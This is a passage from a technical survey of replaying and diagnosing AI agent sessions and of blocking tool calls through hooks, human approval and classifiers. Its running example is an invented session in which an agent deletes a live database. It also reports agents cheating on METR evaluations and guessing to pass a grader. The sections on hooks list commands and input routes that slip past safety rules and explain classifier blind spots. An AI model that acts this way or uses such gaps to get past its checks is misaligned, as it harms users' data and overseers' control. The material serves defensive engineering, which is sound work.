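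Chawla and Koul repeated the full re-execution of the six recordings 20 times and found no divergences. The agents contained simulated models that always give the same reply, so the repetitions show that the replay software works consistently but provide no evidence about recording a real, variable model. The repetitions also add no new cases beyond the original six recordings.

The method succeeded on all six incidents, but they were not a random sample of real failures. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the corrections and the assertions together, and each agent has only three steps, with no loops or retries. They state these limits. Even in a random sample, six successes out of six would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 61%, since $0.61^6$ is about 0.05. The benchmark shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on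 the long, messy sessions that developers most need to reproduce.

### Replay that does new work

Chronicle usually reuses the model's old decisions to test code. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the LOOP Skill Engine, which reuses them to save money on tasks that an agent repeats on a schedule, such as looking up the weather every half hour and logging it. A model carries out the task once while the engine records its tool calls. After that, the engine runs the same calls without a model.

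The engine first checks that the recording is suitable. The list of calls must not be empty, no result may contain an error keyword, and at least one call must write a file. The recording also must not use a particular editing tool that searches for existing text, because that text may differ on the next run. The engine then replaces the parts that should vary with placeholders. In the weather example, it fills in the current time and the new weather report on each run and writes them to the log.

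The tools in this kind of replay act on the real world every time. Side effects are the purpose of the replay, since the engine accepts only recordings that include a write operation.

Wang and colleagues replayed one recording 100 times and got the same sequence of tools each time. Replaying a three-step weather task took 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 7.82 seconds using a model. The title of their paper claims 99% success, but the evaluation doesn't report how often the finished work was correct. It reports costs, speed, identical sequences and recovery from errors.

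A fixed sequence can repeat a mistake as reliably as a success. Suppose a model gets a task right 95% of the time and runs it 30 times. The chance that all 30 runs are right is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. If the engine instead records one run and repeats it perfectly 29 times, that chance rises to 95%. But in the remaining 5% of cases, all 30 runs are wrong, unless the engine's checks reject the recording. The average number of wrong runs is 1.5 either way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the engine keeps a poor first run permanently and doesn't check whether the tools' outputs still make sense.

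### The disk cleanup, replayed

In the invented session, the agent deleted `/srv/old-data`, which held a live database. Suppose an administrator has since restored the database to the same directory from a backup, and a developer on that server wants to replay the session.

| Operation | What happens at the deletion request, c3 | Is the database deleted again? |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | The viewer displays the command and its result | No |
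| Resuming or forking | The harness loads both as part of the conversation | No, but the model may request a new deletion after the next prompt |
| Full re-execution | The harness receives the recorded result, exit code 0 | No, provided that the recorder intercepts every shell command |
| Partial re-execution with the shell live | The harness runs `rm -rf /srv/old-data` | Yes, unless new code blocks it |
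| Replay by the LOOP Skill Engine | The engine runs the recorded command without a model | Yes, if the engine has accepted the recording |

Full re-execution would end with the agent's old message that it had freed 48 GB, although the disk would be as full as before. Someone who saw only that message could not tell whether the replay had been harmless or had caused a second disaster.

The LOOP Skill Engine would reject the session because the agent never used the file-writing tool. If the agent had also written a line to a cleanup log, the recording would meet all the conditions that Wang and colleagues list, because the deletion returned no error and the conditions don't cover whether it was a good idea. The engine would then delete the directory on every scheduled run, including anything people had put there in the meantime.

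Partial re-execution has a less obvious danger when a developer tests a rule against such deletions. The developer will want to see the test fail on the old code before trusting it to pass on the new code, but if the shell is live, the failing test deletes the database. Chawla and Koul therefore advise running destructive tools live only in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose contents can safely be lost. For this session, the developer has to make a disposable copy of `/srv` before starting the replay.

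## Finding the cause of a failure, and checking a test score, from the transcript

Before developers can test a fix by replay, they have to decide which step of the session to fix. A step is one action by an agent, usually together with the resulting tool output. Finding the responsible step, which researchers call failure attribution, is difficult because agents often carry on after something has gone wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes sessions of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it.

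### The step that shows an error and the step that caused it

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a group of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table. At step 16, another agent used it to compare the rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table listed in tenth place. At step 19, the group answered five, but the correct count was six. The error shows at step 19, but step 16 caused it, in the sense that a correct comparison there would have led to the right answer.

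Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this sense of "cause" into a definition. Let $\tau$ be the recorded run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, keep everything before it, put a correct action in its place and adjust the later steps to follow correctly from it. Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

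$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

The definition is too broad if read literally. If every step after the correction goes right, correcting the first mistake in a run always produces a success, even if that mistake was trivial and the agent soon fixed it. In practice, the experts who labelled the data looked for the most severe mistakes, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective.

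In the disk-cleanup session, the agent deleted a live database, so $Z = 1$. The model's request to list the directory, e4, was a sensible precaution, but in e6 it requested the deletion of `old-data`. If it had asked the user about `old-data` instead, the database would have survived, so e6 is the decisive error. No line of the transcript shows an error, because the deletion command succeeded. The failure becomes visible outside the file, when an application can no longer reach its database, and an investigator has to work back from there.

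A narrower prompt or a hook that denies `rm -rf` would also have saved the database. Neither omission was the agent's mistake, so neither can be a decisive error under the definition. The hook is probably the better fix, though, because it would also stop the next such command. A developer can use the decisive error to see where the agent went wrong, but that is not always the best place to make a change.

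### Finding the step by reading

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. The tasks were real-world questions that often required web searches. Three experts spent 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, labelling the decisive errors, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

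The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, which either read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Judging one step at a time worked best, but it named the exact step in only 14.2% of cases, weighting the benchmark's two parts equally. Picking a step at random would have scored 11.6% on the same measure. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

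One part has 126 runs averaging 8.7 steps, and the other has 58 runs averaging 51.6. The chance level is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues put it at 19.06% for the short runs and 4.16% for the long ones, while Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, give 13.5% and 5.2%. Deng and colleagues pooled all 184 runs, so the table weights the two parts by number of runs to make the older results comparable with theirs.

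| Method on Who&When | Exact step named | Results from |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11% or 14% | Cha and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log at once | 10% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o reads one step at a time | 13%, or 20% if it also has the correct answer to the task | Zhang and colleagues |
| Three 2026 models read the whole log at once | 14.7% to 17.9% | Deng and colleagues |
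| The same models read one step at a time | 22.3% to 27.2% | Deng and colleagues |
| The same models use DeFA | 48.9% to 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |

Newer models alone did little to improve the results of reading the whole log. Most of the improvement came from organizing the work. DeFA links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used and lists the steps that may have broken a requirement of the task. For each listed step, it traces where the information came from and what later steps did with it. In the film example, this chain runs from step 12 through step 16 to step 19. A model then chooses among the listed steps.

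However, DeFA's advantage nearly disappears if an approximate answer is enough. With GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once came within three steps of the labelled error in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simpler method did better, at 72.8% against 69.0%. A person who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from DeFA. But a program that automatically restarts the agent from the identified step needs the exact location.

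The elaborate methods also tend to use many tokens. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reduces this by starting from the final result and following the handoffs between agents backward, so that the model reads only the related steps in detail. In the paper's main experiments, this method was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. One of the test sets, LongRCA, has 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, closer to the length of a serious coding session than most runs in Who&When.

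Some of the success on Who&When may come from patterns in the data. Cha and colleagues trained a small statistical model, without a language model, on features such as a step's position and length. It found the exact step in 36.5% of the short runs and 24.1% of the long ones. Always choosing the longest step scored 19.0% on the long runs, the same figure they cite for Claude Sonnet 4. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, a pattern that a model trained on the benchmark can learn from step positions alone. Cha and colleagues trained and tested their model on different runs, but all of them came from this benchmark.

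Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators produced 12,326 failures by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. On 300 of the text-based runs, Deng and colleagues scored 80.3%, while models that simply read the whole log scored 68.3% to 71.7%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

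Who&When Pro has more reliable labels because each inserted error is known to have changed the outcome. But a single error inserted into an otherwise successful run is probably easier to spot than one of several mistakes in a run that failed on its own. Developers mostly face the second kind of failure, so the results of about 50% on Who&When are likely a better guide to what they can expect.

Finding every error is harder than finding the decisive one. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labelled 841 errors in 148 runs that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. Models had to identify each error's location and type. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight tested, had a joint score of 18.3% on the research runs and 5.0% on the software runs. On location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. For comparison, 29% of recorded operations contained at least one error. Length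 was part of the difficulty, as the software logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens and were too long for three of the models to process.

Studies disagree about whether late errors are easier to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that errors in the middle and late parts of a run leave clearer signs, such as a failed command or conflicting evidence. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which uses 486 hand-labelled failures from customer-service and programming tasks, reports that long information gathering delays many critical errors and makes them harder to locate, because the relevant evidence is spread across all the earlier steps. Both could be right, since a late command that fails is easier to spot than one that conflicts with an instruction 100 steps earlier.

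People don't always agree on the step either. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators independently examine 536 failures and choose the earliest step that a repair could usefully target. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.9%. A model's answer may therefore sometimes be defensible even when it differs from a benchmark's label.

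Unreliable answers about single runs can still be useful when many are taken together. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results over many runs of one system, all three reading methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to a program that writes reusable instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's own diagnoses.

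All these methods start from a run already known to have failed. *CatchBench* (2026) therefore separates them from auditing a harness before a run and predicting a failure during one.

### Changing one step and comparing outcomes

A model that reads a transcript can judge, but not test, what would have happened if a step had been different. *Causal Agent Replay* tests this by restoring the conversation at each step, having the same model make the decision again, and letting the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times for each step and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded failure.

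Suppose that in the disk-cleanup session, the model requests the deletion in 30% of fresh attempts. The results might look like this:

| Decision made again | Continuations that delete the database | Drop from the recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| e2: request for directory sizes | 30% | 70 points |
| e4: request to list `old-data` | 30% | 70 points |
| e6: request to delete `old-data` | 30% | 70 points |
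| e8: closing message | 100% | 0 points |

The harmless requests e2 and e4 appear as important as the deletion because a new draw at either step makes the agent repeat all later decisions, including the one at e6. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore names the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Here that is e6, the last point at which a new decision could still have saved the database.

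This rule differs from the definition by Zhang and colleagues, which picks the earliest decisive error, when the agent had a real chance to catch its own mistake. Suppose the model wrongly included `old-data` in a list of directories to delete, then requested the deletion ten steps later. The earliest decisive error is the list. If the model often declines to delete the directory when it makes the later decision again, *Causal Agent Replay* picks the deletion request. If the model always follows its list, making that decision again changes nothing, and the program also picks the list.

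Some failures require two mistakes, and testing one step at a time then counts some of the blame twice. *Causal Agent Replay* divides it with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the model decides again. The chance of failure is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if both decisions are new, 0.3 if one keeps its recorded mistake, and 1 if both do. Each step's share is therefore

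$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455.$$

The two shares add up to 0.91, the whole difference between the recorded failure and a run with two new decisions. In a simulated case where this was the correct answer, *Causal Agent Replay* estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step a share of about zero.

The main weakness is that the paper tests the method only on small simulated cases with a known cause. These cases show that the calculation works, but not how well the method would identify causes in long sessions with real models. The demonstrations also use imitation tools, because tools with real side effects are outside the method's scope. With a live shell, the experiment on e6 would delete the database in about three of every ten continuations, so each continuation would need its own sandbox.

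### Repairing a step or trying again

Rerunning a failed task is easier than diagnosing the failure, but a successful run after a repair does not prove that the repair worked, because the model might have succeeded anyway. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, a record-and-replay system, to distinguish between these two explanations. It performs partial re-execution, using recorded replies up to a chosen step and live ones from there on.

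They gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. All the systems used the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero. The researchers then tried six ways of turning each failure into a success:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.90% |
| Run it again after the system reviews its own failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
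| Run it again with advice from a separate critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Restart from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Restart from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Restart from a suspicious step, with advice about the problem | 1 | 20.15% |

To decide where to restart a failed agent, SymTrace used a set of rules and a language model to check each completed step for four symptoms: breaking a constraint, repeating actions without progress, continuing past an unresolved error, and contradictions between the agent's plan, action and result. When it found one, it restarted the agent from that step with an instruction suited to the symptom. One such restart repaired almost three times as many failures as three full reruns. Reviewing or criticizing the failed answer did no better than trying again.

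It is unclear how much the choice of step contributed, because only the targeted restarts came with advice. Giving the same kind of advice at random steps would have helped separate the two effects. The results also come from a single model, and about 80% of the failures were not repaired.

Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. A developer who changes a prompt and then sees the task pass once has therefore learned little about the change.

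Replaying the recorded beginning reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. A full rerun reproduced the original failure 68.0% of the time, and a replay up to the failing step did so 80.8% of the time. The remaining steps still ran live, and in one case Wikipedia returned an error during the replay after answering the original request normally.

SymTrace also depends on the outside world returning to its earlier state. It checks a step only after the step is complete, so in the disk-cleanup session it could flag the deletion only after the database was gone.

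### Choosing which steps to replay

Testing every step of a 156-step session, with 20 continuations from each, would require 3,120 partial runs. Cha and colleagues try to predict which events are worth testing. Their program, BranchPoint-Latent, describes each event by 13 features, such as how many other events connect to it, whether its content stays in the agent's memory and how new its information is. A statistical model then ranks the events without calling a language model. Replaying from only the top five events would take 100 runs.

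To train and test the program, Cha and colleagues removed one event at a time from recorded runs, replayed the rest and measured how much changed. They checked how many of the five most influential events were among the program's five suggestions. On types of run not seen in training, the program found 93% of them, compared with 73% for their earlier, simpler version. Choosing five events at random found 45%, so many of the runs must have been short enough that five events made up a good part of them.

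A large effect does not mean an event was a mistake. In the disk-cleanup session, removing the accurate list of directory sizes in e3 might well have saved the database, because the model would not have had the size of `old-data`. The program can be used to find events to check, but someone still has to decide whether they were mistakes.

The most serious limitation is that the replays were deterministic, whereas hosted models can vary from run to run. Most of the test runs also came from question-answering, summarization and programming datasets that Cha and colleagues had converted into agent logs. Some logs came from a live agent, but its model had only 1.7 billion parameters. The 93% may therefore not carry over to production systems.

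### Correcting a test score

Many tests of agents check only the final answer or the final state of a system, so a score can be wrong in ways that evaluators can see only in the transcript. They can correct the score no matter how late they find the error.

An agent can pass a test without doing the task. Luan and colleagues describe one that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The pages it retrieved did not contain the observations. In two of the attempted repairs, the agents said that they could not determine the rate, and the automatic grader failed both replies. In a plain rerun, the agent answered 30%, while acknowledging that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer. Anyone who read the transcript would have seen that this answer was a guess.

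The opposite error also occurs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 103 passed runs and 100 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. In 12 of the failed runs, the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Leaving those 12 out would raise the success rate from 50.7% to 53.9%, which could change the order of two closely matched agents.

Cheating can have a much larger effect. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This is called the model's time horizon. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. A pass mark looks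 the same whether or not the agent cheated, so evaluators need a record of how the agent reached its result before they can choose between these scoring rules.

Reading many transcripts together can also explain a score. Huo and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others of about 10,000 runs by programming agents. The study identified departures from the plan as a separate kind of failure, and found that agents did worse with a badly specified plan than with no plan. Pass rates might show that a planning feature had made an agent worse, but developers would have to read the transcripts to find out why.

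At that scale, people can read only a sample. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per run, and each run took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate. At those rates, 10,000 runs would cost about $127,000 and take at least 5,000 hours, so evaluators have good reason to use a model for the first reading.

The model's verdicts need checking too. Luan and colleagues used a model to decide whether a rerun had failed in the same way as the original, then audited 72 of its decisions. They agreed with 64, were uncertain about three, and found five wrong, all because the model had missed a match. Errors in the same direction can shift a total even when they are rare, so an audit should include runs the model passed over as well as those it flagged.

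## How a prompt or tool call is blocked before it acts

A safeguard against deletions has to act before the command runs, because nobody can correct a deletion weeks later the way evaluators can correct a mistake in a test score.

A check can block a proposed prompt or tool call if it receives the prompt or call, the harness waits for its verdict, and a refusal keeps the harness from passing on the prompt or running the tool. A program that receives every command and always approves it is only a recorder, even if the harness waits for it. A program that runs alongside the agent may reject a command, but the harness doesn't wait for its verdict.

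Claude Code has two main points where a hook can meet all three conditions, one for prompts and one for tool calls.

### Checking a prompt

Before the model processes a prompt, Claude Code sends a JSON object to the `UserPromptSubmit` hook. The object includes the session ID, the working directory and the prompt text. According to Anthropic, that text includes any pasted passages that appear on screen only as a placeholder.

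The hook can reject the prompt by returning `"decision": "block"` or by exiting with code 2. It has no decision value for approval, so a hook that allows the prompt can return nothing. The hook can also add text to the model's input.

In the disk-cleanup session, the prompt was a harmless request to free up space. A rule strict enough to reject it would also reject many ordinary requests. The hook could instead have added a sentence saying that `/srv/old-data` holds a live database. That might well have saved the database, but it would not have blocked the deletion, because the model could still have requested it. Prompt checks are better suited to cases where the text itself is the problem, such as a pasted access key that must not reach the model.

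### Checking a tool call

Before a tool starts, a `PreToolUse` hook receives the fields `tool_name`, `tool_input` (the arguments) and `tool_use_id`. For tools that read or edit files, Claude Code first expands the path to its full form, so writing it as a relative path can't get around a rule.

The hook can return one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| `deny` | Cancels the call and gives the model the hook's reason |
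| `defer` | Ends the run and saves the call, so that another program can get an answer and resume the session |
| `ask` | Shows the user a permission prompt |
| `allow` | Skips the usual permission prompt, though rules that deny the call or require a prompt still apply |

When several hooks respond to the same call, Claude Code runs them in parallel, waits for all of them to finish and applies the most restrictive verdict, following the order in the table. Anthropic warns that one hook's denial doesn't stop the others from running. If one hook denies a deletion and another emails the team that a deletion is under way, the team still gets the email.

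The `defer` verdict works only when another program runs Claude Code without its interactive screen and the model has requested a single tool call. The session can then wait for days, until Claude Code deletes its transcript. The transcript contains the saved call while the session waits, but the hook's verdict, not the transcript, keeps the call from running.

A simple script can return an exit code without any JSON. Exit code 0 lets the call continue to the ordinary permission checks. Exit code 2 blocks the call, even if the script has also printed `allow`. Claude Code treats any other code as an error in the hook, and the call normally goes ahead unless the script has also printed a valid verdict. This includes exit code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report failure, so `exit 1` alone does not block a command.

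A denial holds in every permission mode, including the one that skips all permission prompts. The exception is mods, which are plugins that run their own functions inside Claude Code. A mod can approve a call that a hook has blocked if the machine has no administrator-managed settings and the user has not logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

A `PostToolUse` hook also receives the tool's result and can replace the output the model receives, but it runs too late to prevent the action. In the disk-cleanup session, it would have run after the directory was gone.

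*Hooks*, Docker's documentation for its own agent, lists `post_tool_use` among the events that can block. The word "block" can be misleading here, because a block at that point ends the agent's turn after the action has finished. It may prevent the next action but cannot prevent the finished one.

### Blocking the deletion

Suppose the agent in the disk-cleanup session runs in Claude Code, where the shell tool has the name `Bash`. An administrator adds this hook to the settings:

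```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "/opt/hooks/protect-srv.sh",
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The `matcher` limits the hook to shell commands. The script looks for a deletion under `/srv`:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command') || exit 2
if [[ "$command" == *"rm "* && "$command" == *"/srv/"* ]]; then
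  echo "Ask the user before deleting anything under /srv." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The second line uses a small program, `jq`, to extract the command from the JSON object. If the command contains both `/srv/` and `rm` followed by a space, the script prints a reason and exits with code 2.

When the model requests `rm -rf /srv/old-data`, Claude Code starts the script and waits for its result. The script blocks the call, so `rm` never starts. The model receives the script's message as an error from the tool, and entry e7 of the transcript records that error instead of a successful deletion. The model may then ask the user about the directory or look for something else to delete.

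It may also try another command, and the rule is easy to get around by accident:

| Command | Effect if it runs | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf /srv/old-data` | Deletes the database | Blocks it |
| `cd /srv && rm -rf old-data` | Deletes the database | Lets it through, because the text `/srv/` does not appear |
| `find /srv/old-data -delete` | Deletes the database | Lets it through, because the text `rm` does not appear |
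| `grep -r alarm /srv/app` | Searches for the word "alarm" | Blocks it, because "alarm" ends in `rm` |

A more careful script would handle these examples but miss others. For instance, if the model requested `./cleanup.sh`, the hook would receive only the file's name.

Claude Code can also filter commands before it starts a hook script, using an `if` field with a pattern such as `Bash(rm *)`. Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort. If Claude Code can't work out which commands a line of shell code would run, it starts the script anyway, which is safer than skipping it. For a firm prohibition, Anthropic recommends the permission system, where a user or administrator lists what the agent may never do. These rules don't depend on a script, but a rule against `rm` would still not cover `find` with its `-delete` option.

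A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the model phrases it. If the sandbox gives the agent read-only access to `/srv/old-data`, all three deletion commands fail. A sandbox doesn't evaluate individual calls, so it isn't a blocking check in the sense used here, but it may prevent the same harm.

An administrator has to decide in advance what the agent will need, which is difficult. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. An agent told to free disk space must be able to delete something. To set its permissions, the administrator would have to know that `logs` was safe to delete and `old-data` was not, and anyone who knew that could have told the agent.

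### Calls and content that a hook never receives

A correct hook is useless for an action that doesn't trigger it. Anthropic documents several such gaps in Claude Code, along with ways to close them:

| Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A user mentions a file with `@`, and Claude Code inserts its contents into the prompt without a tool call, so no `PreToolUse` hook runs | Add a permission rule against reading that file, or turn off the insertion so that the model has to request the file with a tool |
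| A user types the name of a skill (a saved set of instructions), which bypasses a `PreToolUse` hook on the tool that loads skills | Use a `UserPromptExpansion` hook, which runs when a typed command expands into a prompt |
| A hook covers the file-editing tools, but the agent changes the file with a shell command | Make the hook cover the shell tools as well |
| On Windows, a hook covers only `Bash`, but the agent uses PowerShell, a different shell | Make the hook cover both |
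| Someone edits the settings during a session and removes the hook | Block the change with a `ConfigChange` hook, or have an administrator put the hook in managed settings, which a user's own settings cannot disable |

For shell commands, Anthropic suggests a script that lists changed files, but this is only a partial remedy because the script can list them only after they change. To prevent a change, the hook has to work out from the command which files it would affect, and the `/srv` script shows how easily that goes wrong.

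Mistakes in deployment can have the same effect. Elastic, a search and monitoring company, installed hooks for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on more than 1,100 machines. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* reports that Cursor silently failed to run a script if its path contained a space. Cursor also read the hook settings only at startup, so no hooks ran until people restarted the program, even though the deployment appeared complete on every machine. Elastic was using the hooks only to collect logs, so it lost some data. A company using them to block commands would have had no protection during that time and no warning on the screen.

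### When the check itself fails

A check that crashes gives no verdict, so the harness needs a default. If the action goes ahead, the check fails open. If the harness stops the action, the check fails closed. Harnesses have chosen different defaults:

| | Claude Code | Docker's agent | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before a tool call | `PreToolUse` | `tool_guard` | Separate events for shell commands, file reads and some other actions |
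| Verdicts | Allow, deny, ask, defer | Allow, deny, ask | Allow, deny, ask |
| If the check crashes | The call normally goes ahead | The call stops | The call goes ahead |
| Setting that changes this | `onFailure` | None | `failClosed` |

If the same script ends with exit code 1 and prints nothing, Claude Code normally lets the call continue, while Docker's agent stops it.

Docker's event names can also mislead anyone moving a script between the two. Its `pre_tool_use` isn't equivalent to Claude Code's `PreToolUse` because, by default, it runs only when the agent's safety mode would ask for approval. It therefore skips calls that the agent approves automatically, which no person reviews. Docker recommends `tool_guard` for any check that has to cover every call. If another hook later rewrites the arguments, the agent runs the guard again on the new version, so the rewritten command can't bypass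 the check.

Checks on prompts are weaker in both programs. Docker's agent only displays a warning when a `user_prompt_submit` hook fails, unless the user configures it to block. Claude Code also lets the prompt through by default.

By default, Claude Code gives a `PreToolUse` script ten minutes to finish. If the script hung, the deletion of the database would wait for those ten minutes, and then Claude Code would discard the script's output and pass the call to the ordinary permission checks. In a mode without permission prompts, `rm` would then run. The default limit for `UserPromptSubmit` is 30 seconds.

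Anthropic's remedy is to set `"onFailure": "block"`, as in the example above. Claude Code then blocks the action if the script is missing, crashes, times out or returns invalid output. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script out and asking for a harmless command such as `ls`, which Claude Code should refuse to run.

The setting can't detect a script that fails but still exits with code 0. If the `/srv` script lacked `|| exit 2` on its second line and someone uninstalled `jq`, the script would get an empty command, find nothing to block and exit with code 0, so every deletion would go through. A test should therefore include a command that the hook should block, preferably run where a mistake does no harm.

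Failing closed means that one broken script can stop the agent from running any shell command. Elastic accepted the opposite risk for its logging hooks. Its script of about 280 lines approves the action before writing anything to disk, so a bug can lose a log entry but not hold up a developer. This design is sensible for a recorder, but a security check that approved every action first could not block any of them.

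### Approval by a person

Fixed rules can only catch what their author anticipated. A person who reads `rm -rf /srv/old-data` can ask what is in the directory, even if no rule covers the command. Claude Code waits for an answer when it shows a permission prompt, so a person's approval meets the three conditions for a blocking check.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

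Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in only 143 cases (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

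The testers had less reason to be careful than developers with their own code at risk, so the 13.6% may be too low for real work. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to this difference, and it suggests that adding prompts can make each one less effective.

Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

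### Approval by a model

A language model can also decide whether a tool call goes ahead. Claude Code has a type of hook that sends the proposed call to a model with a short instruction. Another type, which is experimental, starts a second agent that has 60 seconds by default to investigate and decide. In the disk-cleanup session, a second agent could have listed `/srv/old-data` and found the PostgreSQL files.

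Docker's agent has a similar hook that uses a model to judge whether a call is safe. If the model doesn't respond in time or its response is unreadable, the call doesn't run. Docker advises users to combine the hook with fixed rules against obviously dangerous commands, in case someone misleads the model. It also warns that the hook sends the tool's arguments, including any secrets, to that model.

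Anthropic has gone furthest in using a model instead of people to approve actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) handles most approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, except where users or administrators had chosen another default.

Auto mode allows calls to tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, without sending them to the classifier. It does the same for calls that match a user's narrow permission rules, and for edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier.

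The classifier first makes a quick decision in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that decision is to block, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic published the error rates for both stages:

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones |
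|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were approved, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

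The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removes the tool output because that may contain a prompt injection, text planted in a web page or file to make a model follow someone else's instructions.

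In the disk-cleanup session, the classifier would therefore have received the request to free up space and the command to delete `/srv/old-data`, but not the listing with `PG_VERSION` in it. Its rules should still lead it to block the command, because the deletion was irreversible and the user had never mentioned the directory. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger and then wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might have made the same mistake here by treating "free up some space" as permission.

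After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to a person. If it is running without an interactive screen, it ends the process instead.

### How well the classifier compares

Anthropic also gave the classifier the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment with testers. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From the published overlaps, the results divide as follows:

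| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 |

If human reviewers and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 of the harmful ones, or 89.6%. Human review of this quality would have added almost nothing to the classifier. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands each blocked in this experiment, so the comparison covers only the harmful commands they missed.

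Data from real use gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work.

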